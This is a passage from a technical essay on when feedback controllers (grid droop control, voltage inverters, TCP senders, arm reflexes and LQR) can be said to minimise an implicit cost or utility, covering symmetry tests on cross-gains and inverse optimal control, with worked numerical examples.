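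Suppose that the load rises by 30 units and two generators have gains of 2 and 1. The frequency falls by 10 units, on some suitable scale, and the generators supply an extra 20 and 10. A generator with gain k that supplies u extra units has an implied penalty of u² / (2k), so the penalties are 20² / 4 = 100 and 10² / 2 = 50, for a total of 150. Splits of 15 and 15 or of 25 and 5 would both total 168.75. At the split with the lowest total, the penalty for one more unit of power, u / k, is the same for both generators and equals the fall in frequency. Each generator's share can therefore be set from the frequency and its own gain, without measuring the total load or the other generator's gain.

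Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo (2014) prove this in *Breaking the Hierarchy* for microgrids, which are small networks that can run separately from the main grid. Economic dispatch is the problem of choosing the cheapest mix of generation. The paper shows that the resting points of droop-controlled generators match the solutions of a dispatch problem with quadratic costs. The gains have to be inversely proportional to the cost coefficients, so doubling a generator's coefficient halves its gain. Multiplying every gain by the same number leaves the split unchanged, as with the heater. The proof covers networks without closed loops of cable and assumes that no generator or line has reached its limit.

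The converse also holds, so every stable set of droop gains minimises some quadratic cost of generation. However, almost any single resting point would fit such a cost. Dörfler and colleagues show that any feasible split is optimal for some positive coefficients, provided that every generator adjusts its output in the same direction. Even a split of 29 and 1 would be optimal if the second generator's coefficient were 29 times the first's. The testable prediction is that one set of coefficients fits every load. With gains of 2 and 1, a load of 60 should split into 40 and 20. If the first generator can supply only 25, the split is 25 and 35, and the cost needs a barrier at 25 to account for it.

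A dead zone also changes the split. If the first generator ignores the first 3 units of any fall in frequency, a load of 2 goes entirely to the second generator, while a load of 30 divides into 18 and 12. The dead zone adds a linear term to the quadratic implied cost, equal to 3 for every unit the first generator supplies. The cost then has a kink at zero, so the usual proofs, which assume a smooth function, no longer apply. *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016) extends its optimality theorem to cover such kinks.

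The implied cost may differ from the real cost of generation. Engineers often set gains in proportion to the generators' capacities so that each carries a fair share of the load. Each generator's coefficient in the implied cost is then one divided by its capacity, so two generators of the same size have the same coefficient even if one is cheaper and cleaner to run. Dörfler and colleagues suggest giving cheaper or cleaner sources higher gains, which would bring the implied cost closer to the real one.

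Gains also affect how smoothly the grid recovers from a disturbance. Mallada points out in *iDroop* (2016) that raising a generator's gain can reduce the largest drop in frequency, but also makes that generator carry more of the load afterwards. An engineer who changes a gain to steady the grid therefore also changes the implied cost of generation, perhaps unintentionally. Mallada proposes a controller that lets engineers adjust a generator's response during the disturbance separately from its final share of the load.

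### Loops that integrate their errors

Droop control leaves the frequency slightly off its setpoint, as a proportional thermostat leaves a leaky room slightly too cold. Integrating the error removes it when there is one loop, but if two integrating loops with different setpoints are controlling the same variable, their outputs drift apart until one reaches its limit, as McClelland demonstrated.

Suppose the two thermostats each control their own machine in the leaky room, and it is 8 degrees outdoors. For every degree of error, the first changes its machine's output by 2 units per hour and the second by 1. The room settles at 20 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the proportional loops, while the first machine's output keeps falling by 4 units per hour and the second's keeps rising by 4. If the outputs start near zero and the first machine can provide at most 10 units of cooling, it reaches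 its limit after about two and a half hours. Its integrator may keep accumulating error after that, which engineers call integral wind-up. If the second machine can provide 40 units of heat, it then brings the room to 24 degrees, where it supplies 11.6 units, of which 10 cancel the cooling and 1.6 replace the heat lost through the walls.

A quadratic cost with weights of 2 and 1 would fit a record of the first two hours. A single setpoint of 24 would fit a record of the next day, although the gains and setpoints never change. No function of temperature alone can describe both periods, because the room stays at 20 degrees at first and later moves away from that temperature.

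Small measurement errors are enough to cause this on a grid, because a generator that reads the frequency too high behaves as if its setpoint were too low. In *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems*, Dörfler and Grammatico (2016) prove that a grid with several such integrators can settle at a common frequency only if all their measurement errors are identical. In their simulation of the New England grid, random errors in the controllers' measurements made the frequency unstable.

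One remedy is to let each integrator leak, so that it steadily loses a small fraction of its output. At rest, the leak balances the integration, so the output equals the error times the integration rate divided by the leak rate. A leaky integrator therefore settles like a proportional loop with a high gain. With a leak of 0.1 per hour, the thermostats act like proportional loops with gains of 20 and 10, and the room settles at 19.96 degrees. The quadratic cost applies again, but the machines must run at about −39 and +40 units to supply a net 1.2. With the limits given above, the first machine would still reach its maximum.

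Another remedy is to keep only one integrator. *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* suggests either distributing its output among the motors or giving one motor an integrating controller and the others proportional ones. In the second case, once the error is back to zero, the proportional controllers return to their normal outputs and the integrating one carries the whole change in load. Dörfler and colleagues object to this arrangement on a microgrid because it places a large and unpredictable burden on a single generator.

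Dörfler and Grammatico instead propose a central controller that integrates an average of many frequency measurements and broadcasts the result to every generator. The signal works like a price. Each generator raises its output until the cost of one more unit equals the signal, which minimizes the total cost without any generator having to share its cost data. The frequency returns to its nominal value, and the generators' response curves determine how output is divided among them.

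Even when the setpoints agree and the measurements are perfect, separate integrators do not determine how the effort is divided, as the two motors on one shaft showed. Dörfler and colleagues simulated a microgrid with 16 generators, half of them rated for twice as much power as the rest, and changed one load. They compared separate integrators with a scheme in which neighbouring generators also exchange messages to keep their corrections in proportion. Both schemes restored the frequency quickly and in much the same way. But the generators' outputs differed greatly between the schemes, and only the second shared the load in proportion to capacity and minimized the total cost. An observer who saw only the frequency would have had no reason to attribute different goals to the two schemes.

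### Voltage and the cost of the wires

Voltage varies across a network, so one controller's effect on another depends on the wires between them. The controllers here are inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. They can raise the local voltage by supplying reactive power, which flows back and forth but delivers no energy on average.

Zhou and colleagues study inverters that each respond only to their own voltage, on a tree-shaped network fed by one substation. Using a simplified linear model, they prove that the system has exactly one resting point, which minimises a single cost. One part of this cost is the cost of effort, which comes from the inverters' response curves as described above. The other part penalises the first point on the network for departing from the nominal voltage, and every other point for differing in voltage from its neighbours. Each squared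 difference is divided by the reactance of the line between the two points, a measure of how strongly the line resists alternating current. No inverter measures its neighbour's voltage, so this part of the "utility" comes entirely from the wires.

The resting point is the minimum of the cost, but the network may not reach it. Suppose that the voltage would be 6% too low without the inverter, that each unit of reactive power raises it by 0.5%, and that the inverter has a gain of 1, meaning it supplies 1 unit for each percentage point of error. The resting point is 4 units, with the voltage 4% too low. A gain of 4 would move the resting point to 8 units, with the voltage only 2% too low. But the inverter in this model measures the voltage, sets its whole output at once and then measures again. Starting from zero, it would supply 24 units and push the voltage 6% too high. It would then supply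 −24 and push the voltage 18% too low, and the swings would grow until the equipment reached its limits. Zhou and colleagues solve this by having the inverter move only part of the way at each step. This leaves the cost and the resting point unchanged, and the network settles there if the steps are small enough.

Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo (2015), in *Voltage Stabilization in Microgrids via Quadratic Droop Control*, analyse a controller whose response is quadratic in the voltage, as reactive power itself is. They prove that its resting point minimises the sum of the reactive power absorbed by the lines, the reactive power used by the loads, and the weighted squared voltage errors at the inverters. Conversely, any set of gains for this controller corresponds to a problem of this kind, in which the size of each gain is the weight on that inverter's voltage error. The proof assumes loads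 that draw less power as the voltage falls.

Multiplying all the gains by ten left the heater at 20 degrees, but here it changes the compromise, because it scales the weights on the voltage errors and leaves the terms for the lines and loads unchanged. The lines act like an extra control loop, as the leaky wall did.

The network also affects how much reactive power each inverter supplies. Simpson-Porco and colleagues find that if the gains are very low, each inverter supplies reactive power in proportion to its gain, wherever it is. If the gains are very high, each load draws mainly on the electrically closest inverters, and the ratio of the gains stops mattering. In their simulation of three inverters, two had twice the gain of the third and should have supplied equal amounts. They supplied unequal amounts when the gains were high, but when the researchers cut all the gains to 5% of their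 original values, the two supplied equal amounts, each twice as much as the third. However, the voltages were much lower, and when demand at two of the five loads doubled, the voltage collapsed and did not recover. The simulated loads tried to draw constant power even as the voltage fell, so they were outside the conditions under which the controller is known to minimise a cost.

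## Several loops and several actuators: the symmetry test

In the voltage networks, each inverter responds only to its own voltage, and only the wires connect one loop to another. In many controllers, an error in one variable can drive an actuator that moves a different variable, and the strength of that connection is called a cross-gain. Loops with cross-gains may have no potential function, even when their gains are fixed, their demands add together and they return reliably to a single resting point.

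### Matching cross-gains

Suppose that two motors hold a puck at a point on a table. One pushes it east or west, the other north or south. Let x be the puck's distance east of the setpoint and y its distance north, both in metres, so that the errors are −x and −y. The forces in newtons are

push east = −2x − y

push north = −2y.

Each motor has a gain of 2 on its own error. The east motor also responds to the north error, with a cross-gain of 1, but the north motor does not respond to the east error. The gain matrix K, with a row for each motor and a column for each error, is [[2, 1], [0, 2]].

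If this push had a potential V, the push in each direction would be the downhill slope of V in that direction. The push east would then change at the rate −∂²V/∂x∂y when the puck moved north, and the push north would change at the same rate when the puck moved east, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. These rates are the two cross-gains with their signs reversed. A potential therefore requires equal cross-gains, but here they are 1 and 0.

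The converse depends on work, in the physicist's sense of force times distance. Suppose someone carries the puck slowly anticlockwise round a small rectangle of width a and height b. The westward push is stronger along the top side than along the bottom by b times the east motor's cross-gain, and the person travels west along the top. The vertical sides make a similar contribution with the opposite sign. Over the whole circuit the motors do work equal to

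a × b × (east motor's cross-gain − north motor's cross-gain).

If the cross-gains match everywhere, the work around every small rectangle is zero. The work around any larger circuit is also zero, because one can fill the circuit with small rectangles, and the work along their shared sides cancels. The work between two points therefore does not depend on the route, so one can define V at any point as the work needed to carry the puck there from the setpoint. A smooth push thus has a potential exactly when its cross-gains match at every point. With more than two variables, every pair of cross-gains has to match, which makes K symmetric.

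The argument assumes that the push is defined over the whole state space, because a circuit round a hole cannot be filled with rectangles. For example, suppose a push circles a pillar with strength 1/r, where r is the distance from the pillar's centre. Its cross-gains match everywhere outside the pillar, but it does 2π units of work on every lap.

Symmetry and stability are separate properties. The gains [[1, 2], [2, 1]] are symmetric, so they have a potential, but the potential is saddle-shaped. A puck that starts a metre east and a metre south of the setpoint moves further away, because each motor responds more to the other motor's error than to its own. The asymmetric gains in the main example return the puck to the setpoint from any starting point.

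### A lap round the square

Now let someone carry the puck anticlockwise round a square with sides of one metre, starting from the setpoint.

| Side of the square | Push along the direction of travel | Work done by the motors |
|---|---|---|
| East, away from the setpoint | 0 falling to −2 newtons | −1 joule |
| North | 0 falling to −2 newtons | −1 joule |
| West | 3 falling to 1 newtons | +2 joules |
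| South, back to the setpoint | 2 falling to 0 newtons | +1 joule |

The person puts in 2 joules and gets 3 back. The puck is where it started, so another lap yields another joule. On a clockwise lap, the person loses a joule. If the north motor had a matching cross-gain of 1, the northward side would take 2 joules instead of 1, and the net work over the lap would be zero. The potential would then be x² + xy + y².

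This resembles a money pump, except that an agent in a money pump accepts every trade, while the motors oppose motion along the first two sides of the square. That difference disappears if the path is an anticlockwise circle centred on the setpoint. On a circle of radius one, the motors' push in the direction of travel equals y², which is positive everywhere except due east and due west of the setpoint, where it is zero. The motors therefore never oppose the motion, and one lap yields π joules.

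The loss is also different. The carrier gains energy from the motors' power supply, but neither loop senses the power supply, so nothing in the controller records the loss. Schwarz's stipulation about wealth has no counterpart here unless someone adds one. If the motors ran on a battery and a third loop held the battery's charge near a setpoint, the charge would be part of the state. A lap would then leave that loop with an error, and the system would end in a worse state by its own measure.

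Left alone, the puck returns to the setpoint without circling, and its distance from the setpoint shrinks all the way, as it would if the motors minimised distance. But they don't, as a test with a rail shows. The rail follows the ellipse 9x² + 4xy + 8y² = 9, which surrounds the setpoint. A system that minimised distance would stop at one of the two points on the rail nearest the setpoint. These motors push the puck forwards at every point of an anticlockwise lap, so if friction is slight it keeps going round.

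### Direction without size

Someone who wants only a ranking of states might object that the symmetry test is too strict. A preference between small moves depends only on the direction of the push, but a potential must also match its size. For a ranking, it might be enough if the push equalled the uphill slope of some utility multiplied by a positive factor that varied from state to state. The work around a circuit could then be nonzero even though the ranking was consistent.

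In two dimensions this objection succeeds in any small region away from the resting point. We can draw curves there that are everywhere at right angles to the push. The push neither helps nor resists a small move along such a curve, so these are the indifference curves. Numbering them in the order the push crosses them gives a utility for that region.

No continuous utility function can describe the puck's behaviour around its setpoint. An indifference curve that starts a metre east of the setpoint and runs anticlockwise spirals outwards, and after one lap it is about 5.1 metres east. A continuous utility would have to give these two points the same value, even though the motors push the puck inwards all along the line between them. Followed clockwise, the curve winds into the setpoint, so by continuity every point on it would have the setpoint's value. The same holds for every other indifference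 curve, so the utility would be constant. In two variables this happens with any asymmetric K whose loops bring the state back to its setpoint. If the asymmetry is strong enough, the curves run into the setpoint without spiralling, but the utility would still have to be constant.

With three variables, the objection usually fails even in small regions. The mismatched cross-gains define an axis of swirl, and a rescaled potential exists in a region only if the push is perpendicular to that axis everywhere in the region. With fixed asymmetric gains that always return the state to its setpoint, the push is perpendicular to the axis on at most a single plane.

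Economists call the corresponding question about consumers the integrability problem. At each combination of goods, a consumer's choices reveal the rates at which she would exchange a little of one good for another. These rates determine a direction but not a magnitude, and they define a small piece of an indifference surface at that point. The problem is whether the pieces fit together into whole surfaces. For two goods they do, under mild conditions. For three or more, they fit only if the consumer's responses to prices satisfy a separate symmetry condition. Textbook consumers always want more of every good, so they have no resting point for the indifference curves to run into, whereas feedback loops with setpoints usually do.

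### Unequal speeds and arbitrary units

Asymmetric speeds do not always rule out a potential. For example, the puck could have the symmetric gains [[2, 1], [1, 2]] but sit on slides that let a newton move it at 2 metres per second eastwards and only 1 metre per second northwards. An observer would then find that a metre of north error adds 2 metres per second to the eastward motion, while a metre of east error adds only 1 metre per second to the northward motion. The potential still exists and falls throughout the puck's return. Dividing each speed by the speed its slide allows per newton recovers the symmetric gains.

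Units can have the same effect. If one loop controls temperature and another humidity, the size of each cross-gain depends on the scales chosen, and no common unit like the joule fixes those scales. When two variables have cross-gains of the same sign, some choice of scales always makes them match, so the test is informative only if something independent fixes the scales. With three variables, the product of the cross-gains around the triangle in one direction must equal the product in the other, and rescaling cannot change whether this holds. The original puck also fails at any scale, because its cross-gains are 0 and 1 and no rescaling can make them equal.

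### Senders on the internet

Computers use a protocol called TCP to adjust how fast they send data over the internet. A sender speeds up while packets get through and slows down when they are lost or delayed. Each sender has information only about its own route, so the division of capacity among millions of senders is a compromise that no single machine computes.

When each sender uses a single route, the compromise has an implicit utility. *Network Congestion Control with Markovian Multipath Routing* (Cominetti and Guzmán, 2011) derives it for senders that respond to queueing delay along their route. Each sender has a curve that gives, for each rate, the delay at which it would send at that rate. The sender's utility is the area under this curve, just as the inverters' cost of effort is the area under a curve. The network's resting point maximises the sum of these utilities minus a penalty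 for congestion on the links.

They work this out for TCP Vegas. A Vegas sender uses the shortest round trip it has observed as an estimate D of the round-trip time without queues. It then adjusts its sending to keep its actual rate a fixed amount α below the rate it would have with no queues. At rest, its rate is αD divided by the queueing delay, so its utility is αD times the logarithm of its rate. If two senders with the same α share a single congested link, and one has twice the other's round-trip time without queues, it gets twice the other's rate. The formula therefore gives more weight to senders with longer round trips, whether or not anyone intended it.

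The cross-effects between these senders match because of how they share links. If two routes have a link in common, extra traffic from either sender lengthens the same queue, which delays both equally. The symmetry comes from the network, without any coordination between senders, as it came from the wires for voltage.

A phone with both Wi-Fi and a mobile connection can use two routes at once, and its algorithm must determine how the rate on one affects the rate on the other. Peng, Walid and colleagues (2013), in *Multipath TCP*, model the change in rate on each route as a speed factor times the difference between the actual loss rate on that route and a break-even loss rate, φ, at which the sender would hold its rate steady. φ may depend on the sender's rates on all its routes. The speed factor affects how the rates approach a resting point but not where that point is, so the symmetry test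 applies to φ alone.

Their condition C0 requires the Jacobian of φ to be continuous and symmetric for every sender and every set of rates. This matrix shows how the break-even loss rate on each route changes with the rate on each route. They prove that C0 holds if and only if the senders have smooth, concave utilities whose sum is maximised, within the links' capacities, at the network's resting point. A sender with one route always passes the symmetry test, because its matrix has a single entry.

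The table applies their formulas to a sender with rates of 1 and 2 on two routes with equal round-trip times, in the model's scaled units. The middle columns show how much the break-even loss rate on one route changes per unit of sending rate on the other.

| Algorithm | Slow route's break-even loss, per unit of rate on the fast route | Fast route's break-even loss, per unit of rate on the slow route | Has a utility | Guaranteed a single resting point |
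|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWTCP | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Coupled | −0.15 | −0.15 | Yes | No |
| Semicoupled | −0.22 | −0.11 | No | Yes |
| Max | −0.07 | −0.15 | No | Yes |

EWTCP runs a separate loop on each route, so it has no cross-gains that could differ. Coupled responds only to the sender's total rate, so its formula gives equal cross-gains when the routes have equal round-trip times, but not otherwise. Peng and colleagues list Coupled as satisfying C0 without that condition.

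The last two columns show that having a utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a single resting point. The utility for Coupled is −2 divided by the sender's total rate. It does not depend on how the sender splits its traffic, so the network can have many resting points. Semicoupled and Max have no utility of this kind, but Peng and colleagues prove that each has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any start. The proof assumes that each sender has at most eight routes, with equal round-trip times, and that the links' effects on the routes are independent of one another. It also requires the symmetric part of the Jacobian to be negative definite, which means roughly that raising a sender's rates lowers its break-even loss rates overall. This condition does not depend on the antisymmetric part.

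The researchers also didn't need a utility function to predict how senders would share capacity. They prove that if two algorithms meet certain further conditions, the one with lower break-even loss rates takes less capacity from single-route senders on a shared link. EWTCP, Semicoupled and Max meet these conditions under the assumptions above. Coupled fails two of them, but the researchers still predict that it takes the least. To test the predicted order, they set up Linux machines on two links of 60 megabits per second, with 30 multipath and 30 single-route senders. As predicted, the single-route senders averaged the least alongside EWTCP (0.95 megabits per second), followed by Semicoupled (1.07), Max (1.13) and Coupled (1.29).

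The objection about direction has some merit here. For Semicoupled, the break-even loss rate on a route is 2 divided by the product of that route's rate and the total rate. Dropping the 2 and the total rate, which are the same for every route, leaves 1 divided by the route's own rate, which is the slope of a logarithm. A Semicoupled sender therefore ranks combinations of rates by the sum of their logarithms, and so does a Max sender. At rest, either sender loses the same number of packets per second on each route, like a shopper who spends equal amounts on two goods. The curves never reach a resting point, because the break-even loss rate is always above zero.

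But a ranking for each sender does not give a utility for the network. When senders compete for a link, the division depends on how much loss each one withstands, which the ranking leaves out. The shopper's total budget also changes with the amount she buys. Some senders do not even have a ranking. Peng and colleagues propose an algorithm, Balia, whose break-even loss rates combine those of Coupled and Max. In their model, a Balia sender with three routes at three different rates fails the test for three variables, so no rescaling yields a ranking.

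### Reflexes in the human arm

For a limb, the work in the symmetry test is physical energy. In *Neural, mechanical, and geometric factors subserving arm posture in humans*, Mussa-Ivaldi, Hogan and Bizzi (1985) asked people to hold a hand still in the horizontal plane while motors moved it slightly in different directions. The motors held the hand in each new position while the researchers measured the force with which the arm pushed back.

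Shadmehr and Wise's *Stiffness of the Human Arm* explains how to get a matrix from such measurements. The researchers use least squares to fit four numbers that predict the eastward and northward forces from the eastward and northward displacements. These numbers form the arm's stiffness matrix, which corresponds to K for the puck. The arm is stiffest along the line from the hand to the shoulder. In a related experiment, volunteers closed their eyes and tried not to intervene while a robot pulled the hand away. The restoring force often pointed to one side of the starting position. That alone doesn't show asymmetry in the matrix, since a spring that is stiffer in one direction than another can also pull to one side.

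Splitting the matrix into two parts separates the two effects. The average of the matrix and its mirror image across the diagonal is symmetric, and behaves like a set of springs with a potential. The remainder is antisymmetric and pushes the hand at right angles to its displacement. For the puck, this sideways force is half a newton per metre of distance from the setpoint. A common measure of asymmetry compares the sizes of the two parts, and is about 26% for the puck.

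Two later papers summarise the 1985 results differently. Bunderson, Ting and Burkholder (2007) report in *Asymmetric interjoint feedback contributes to postural control of redundant multi-link systems* that symmetry held for only two of the four subjects, and that a symmetric stiffness left an average of 6.5% of the forces unexplained. Piovesan, Pierobon and colleagues (2012) report in *Measuring Multi-Joint Stiffness during Single Movements* that the asymmetry was not statistically significant for most subjects, and that where it was significant it was much smaller than the springlike force. The summaries conflict on the count, since two of four is not most. Bunderson's is more specific and probably safer to use. Both summaries agree that the effect was small, which matters more than the count because, with four subjects, the number of significant results depends heavily on the precision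 of the measurements.

Whether 6.5% is negligible depends on the use. Suppose an arm were equally stiff in all directions and the antisymmetric part of its stiffness were 6.5% of the symmetric part. Guiding the hand once around a small circle, in the direction of the swirl, would extract about 80% of the energy needed to pull the hand out to that circle. Ignoring the antisymmetric part would cause only a slight error in predicting the response to a single push, but a few laps would extract more energy than it took to pull the hand out. The muscles would supply this energy, as the power supply did for the puck.

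Later measurements vary widely. Bunderson and colleagues cite one study in which the non-conservative part made up as much as 23% of the force at the hand. In another, it reached 41% for one subject and was 25% or less for the rest. Most studies found the arm to be mainly symmetric, and all of them restricted its movement to a plane so that only two joints moved.

Piovesan and colleagues doubt several of the larger figures. The study with the 41% subject did not test whether the asymmetry was significant, and the margins of error for the two cross-terms may have overlapped. Another group found strong asymmetry between the elbow and wrist, but measured it with the hand outstretched, where the conversion between joint angles and hand position breaks down. Some studies of moving arms also left out an asymmetric term that depends on joint speed, and they measured stiffness mid-reach, when the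 joints turn fastest. These objections are reasonable, but the method that Piovesan and colleagues propose assumes symmetry, so it could not detect an exception.

Neville Hogan, one of the 1985 researchers, argued that a real asymmetry would come from reflexes. Muscles act partly as springs, and some cross two joints, so bending the elbow also changes the torque at the shoulder. A passive spring must couple the joints equally in both directions, or one could extract energy from it by moving the limb around a closed path. Reflexes can couple them unequally, because a nerve signal from a stretched shoulder muscle can excite an elbow muscle strongly while the return connection is weak, and the muscles draw on the body's energy to produce the force. Hogan was arguing for symmetric control, which would let the brain specify a posture by choosing a potential with its lowest point at that posture.

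Bunderson and colleagues tested whether unequal reflexes might have a use. They modelled a three-jointed limb in a posture based on a standing cat's, and calculated the feedback gains that minimised a cost function of error and effort over time. When the task was to keep every joint at its own angle, the best gains were symmetric. When the task was mainly to keep the foot in place, so that the joints could trade off against one another, the best gains were asymmetric. Rotating the joint nearest the body produced almost ten times as much torque at the furthest joint as the same rotation of the furthest joint produced at the nearest. The asymmetric controller improved control of the foot's position by 16% and used 21% less energy than the symmetric one. The asymmetric gains have no potential function, but the researchers obtained them by minimising a single scalar cost function.

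## Reading a cost over time out of the gains

Bunderson and colleagues started with a cost and found the gains that minimise it. Someone studying an existing system has to work in the other direction, because they can measure its gains but may have no written cost to start from. Control theorists call this inverse optimal control. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) posed an early version in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. They started from an optimal policy and the constraints on it, and looked for the "criterion function or functions" that lead to it. They allowed for more than one function, and one set of gains does often fit many costs.

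### From a gain to a cost

The usual forward problem is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. Let x be a variable's distance from its setpoint and u the controller's output. The variable changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where a describes what the variable does when left alone and b is the strength of the actuator. The cost over time is the total of qx² + ru² from now on. The state cost q penalises distance from the setpoint, and the effort cost r penalises output. The best controller turns out to be a proportional one, u = −kx.

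To find k, write px² for the lowest total cost that any controller can achieve from x onwards. Under the best control, the cost in each instant equals the fall in this remaining total. Under any other control it is larger. The expression

qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu)

therefore has a minimum of zero. The minimum is at u = −(bp/r)x, so k = bp/r, and setting the expression to zero there gives q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0. This is the simplest case of the Riccati equation, which LQR software solves for systems with many variables. The inverse problem runs the same algebra backwards. Replacing p with rk/b gives

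q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

For the two thermostats in the sealed room, a is 0, b is 1 and the combined gain is 3, so the ratio is 9. This is why the pair minimized the total penalty when the penalty was 9 × (T − 20)² plus the squared output. In a leaky room a is negative, so every positive gain implies a positive ratio.

A variable that moves away from its setpoint when uncontrolled is harder to fit. Suppose that a and b are both 1, so that without control the variable's distance from its setpoint grows at a rate equal to that distance. Any gain above 1 brings the variable back. The table gives the totals for a variable that starts at a distance of 1.

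| Gain | Total squared distance | Total squared effort | Implied q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.13 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.13 | 15 |

Above a gain of 2, raising the gain reduces error but takes more effort, and the implied ratio gives the rate of exchange between them. Below 2 there is no such trade-off, because a slower controller has to push against the runaway for longer. A controller with a gain of 1.5 ends up with more error and more effort than one with a gain of 2, so no cost that penalises both could favour it. The formula gives it a ratio of −0.75, which would mean a cost that rewards deviation. That cost would also need a separate rule that the variable must return to its setpoint, because otherwise the best policy would be to do nothing and let the deviation grow for ever.

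So a loop can be stable, and can look purposeful by the test of resisting disturbances, without minimising any cost of the usual kind.

### Kalman's condition

Rudolf Kalman found the general condition in 1964 for systems with one actuator and any number of state variables. Suppose a disturbance pushes on the system through the same channel as the actuator and oscillates at a steady frequency. Apart from some technical requirements, a stabilising feedback law minimises a quadratic cost with a non-negative state cost exactly when the net push (the disturbance plus the correction) is no larger than the disturbance alone at every frequency.

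When a constant push of 1 unit acts on the runaway variable and the controller's gain is 1.5, the variable settles at a distance of 2, where the controller's output is −3. The disturbance and the output add up to a net push of −2, twice the size of the disturbance. With a gain of 2 the net push is −1, which just meets the condition, and with a gain of 3 it is −0.5.

One half of the proof follows from a formula that a control-engineering problem sheet, *Exercise 6 LQG and H∞*, asks students to derive. With a single actuator it reduces to

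r × |1 + G|² = r + a term that comes from the state cost.

Here G is the loop gain at a given frequency, and the net push is the disturbance divided by 1 + G. If the state cost is never negative, neither is the last term, so |1 + G| is at least 1 and feedback cannot amplify the disturbance.

Kalman's condition excludes some fairly ordinary controllers. Suppose a motor holds a 1-kilogram mass at a setpoint, with one loop that responds to position and another that responds to velocity. If the position gain is β, the velocity gain is α, and the effort cost is 1, the implied state costs are β² on position and α² − 2β on velocity. With a position gain of 1 and a velocity gain of 1.2, the mass returns to its setpoint after overshooting by about 9%. But the implied cost on velocity is −0.56, which would reward moving fast.

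This controller can still be optimal if other costs are allowed. Brockett, in a 1970s paper on optimal linear systems with polynomial costs, keeps the state cost non-negative but raises effort to the fourth, sixth or a higher power, with a state cost of the same degree. For the mass on the motor, quadratic costs require a damping ratio, α / (2√β), of at least 0.707. The minimum falls to 0.577 with fourth powers and approaches 0.5 as the power rises. The controller in the example has a ratio of 0.6, so it minimises a cost with fourth powers but no quadratic cost of Kalman's kind. Brockett adds that still more linear laws are optimal if the state cost need not be a polynomial.

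### Costs that fit every gain

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, removed the restriction almost entirely. They showed that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state (static feedback) is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost may include a product of state and control. If it may also include rates of change of the control, the result extends to controllers with memory, such as those that integrate their errors.

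It is easy to see how a product makes this possible. For the gain of 1.5, take the cost

(u + 1.5x)² = 2.25x² + 3xu + u².

This cost is zero when the controller acts as it actually does and positive when it acts in any other way. The cost is never negative, so a ban on valuing deviation does not exclude it. A cost of the same form also fits a gain of 0.5, which lets the variable run away, and a gain of −1, which drives it away faster. This is again the weak sense of maximising, with a quadratic function replacing a function that assigns 1 to the actual history.

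Some products of state and control have a physical meaning, though. The mechanical power a motor delivers is its force, which is the control, times the velocity of the load, which is part of the state. Someone who knows the price of the motor's electricity can measure the size of the product term, so the claim that the controller minimises the electricity bill could be wrong.

One might hope to separate the costs with content from the empty ones by looking at how they rank different courses of behaviour. On a fixed system this doesn't work. Consider a gain of 3 on the runaway variable, which fits the respectable cost 3x² + u² as well as the empty cost (u + 3x)². Expanding the square gives

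3x² + u² = (u + 3x)² − the rate of change of 3x².

If the behaviour ends at the setpoint, the last term adds up to three times the square of the starting distance, whatever the controller did in between. For a given start, the two totals therefore differ by a constant and rank all successful returns in the same order.

The costs 3x² + u² and (u + 3x)² predict different gains once the system changes. If someone replaced the actuator with one twice as strong, a controller that minimised 3x² + u² would lower its gain from 3 to about 2.30. If instead the variable stopped running away, so that a fell from 1 to 0, it would lower its gain to about 1.73. A controller that minimised (u + 3x)² would keep a gain of 3 in both cases. Saying that a system "has" the first cost is therefore a claim about how its gains would change under other conditions. That claim might be true of an animal that relearns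 its movements after an injury, or of an engineer who retunes a machine. It is false of a loop with fixed gains, whose implied cost changes with its surroundings, as the thermostats' weights did when someone insulated the second room.

### When many costs fit the same gains

Even if the cost has no products of state and control, the gains may not determine it uniquely. *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* (Casti, 1974) derives equations for all the costs that a given feedback law minimises, and works them out for linear systems with a fixed effort cost. The state cost is unique only if there are as many actuators as state variables and the actuators can move the variables independently. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to share an optimal law, again for fixed dynamics.

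The mass on the motor has two state variables, position and velocity, and one actuator. The controller's gains determine the costs on squared position and squared velocity, but leave the coefficient on position times velocity undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless because position times velocity adds up over time to half the change in squared position, which is the same for every controller that brings the mass to rest at the setpoint. Likewise, if two state costs have the same optimal law under the same effort cost, their totals over time differ by an amount that is the same for every controller that brings the system to rest at its setpoint.

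With several actuators the effort cost is usually unknown too, and then the ambiguity has consequences. Return to the puck, with two motors and slides that let each newton move it at 1 metre per second. Raise the north motor's gain on its own error from 2 to 3, so that the gain matrix is [[2, 1], [0, 3]]. The cross-gains are still 1 and 0, so the push has no potential function. But the gains minimise a cost over time. If e and n are the pushes east and north, one such cost is

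4x² − 8xy + 13y² + e² − 2en + 2n².

The effort term penalizes pushing east and north together less than pushing east and south together. The total penalty still to come from any point is 2x² − 4xy + 5y², which decreases all the way back to the setpoint. It is not a potential, because the motors do not push straight down its slope. They push in the direction that reduces it most for a given effort penalty, and that direction is tilted away from the slope because the effort penalty depends on direction.

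The 2 in front of n² can be any number greater than 1, with a suitable change to the state cost. All these costs give the same best course, but they differ in how heavily they penalize the alternatives. Two observers using different costs could therefore make different predictions about what the puck would do with a broken north motor. Asymmetry alone does not guarantee that such a cost exists. With the original gains, [[2, 1], [0, 2]], the only effort costs that satisfy the equations put no cost on the east motor's effort.

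### Standing after a stroke

Similar asymmetries appear in a model of how people stand. *Foot–ground force quantifies impaired balance control mechanisms post-stroke* (Shiozawa, Sugimoto-Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier with 22 unimpaired people of similar age. The participants stood still with each foot on a plate that recorded the force from the ground. As a person sways, the position and direction of this force change. The lines along which it acts cross at a point whose height depends on the frequency of the sway. The researchers computed this height at 11 frequencies between 1 and 6 hertz.

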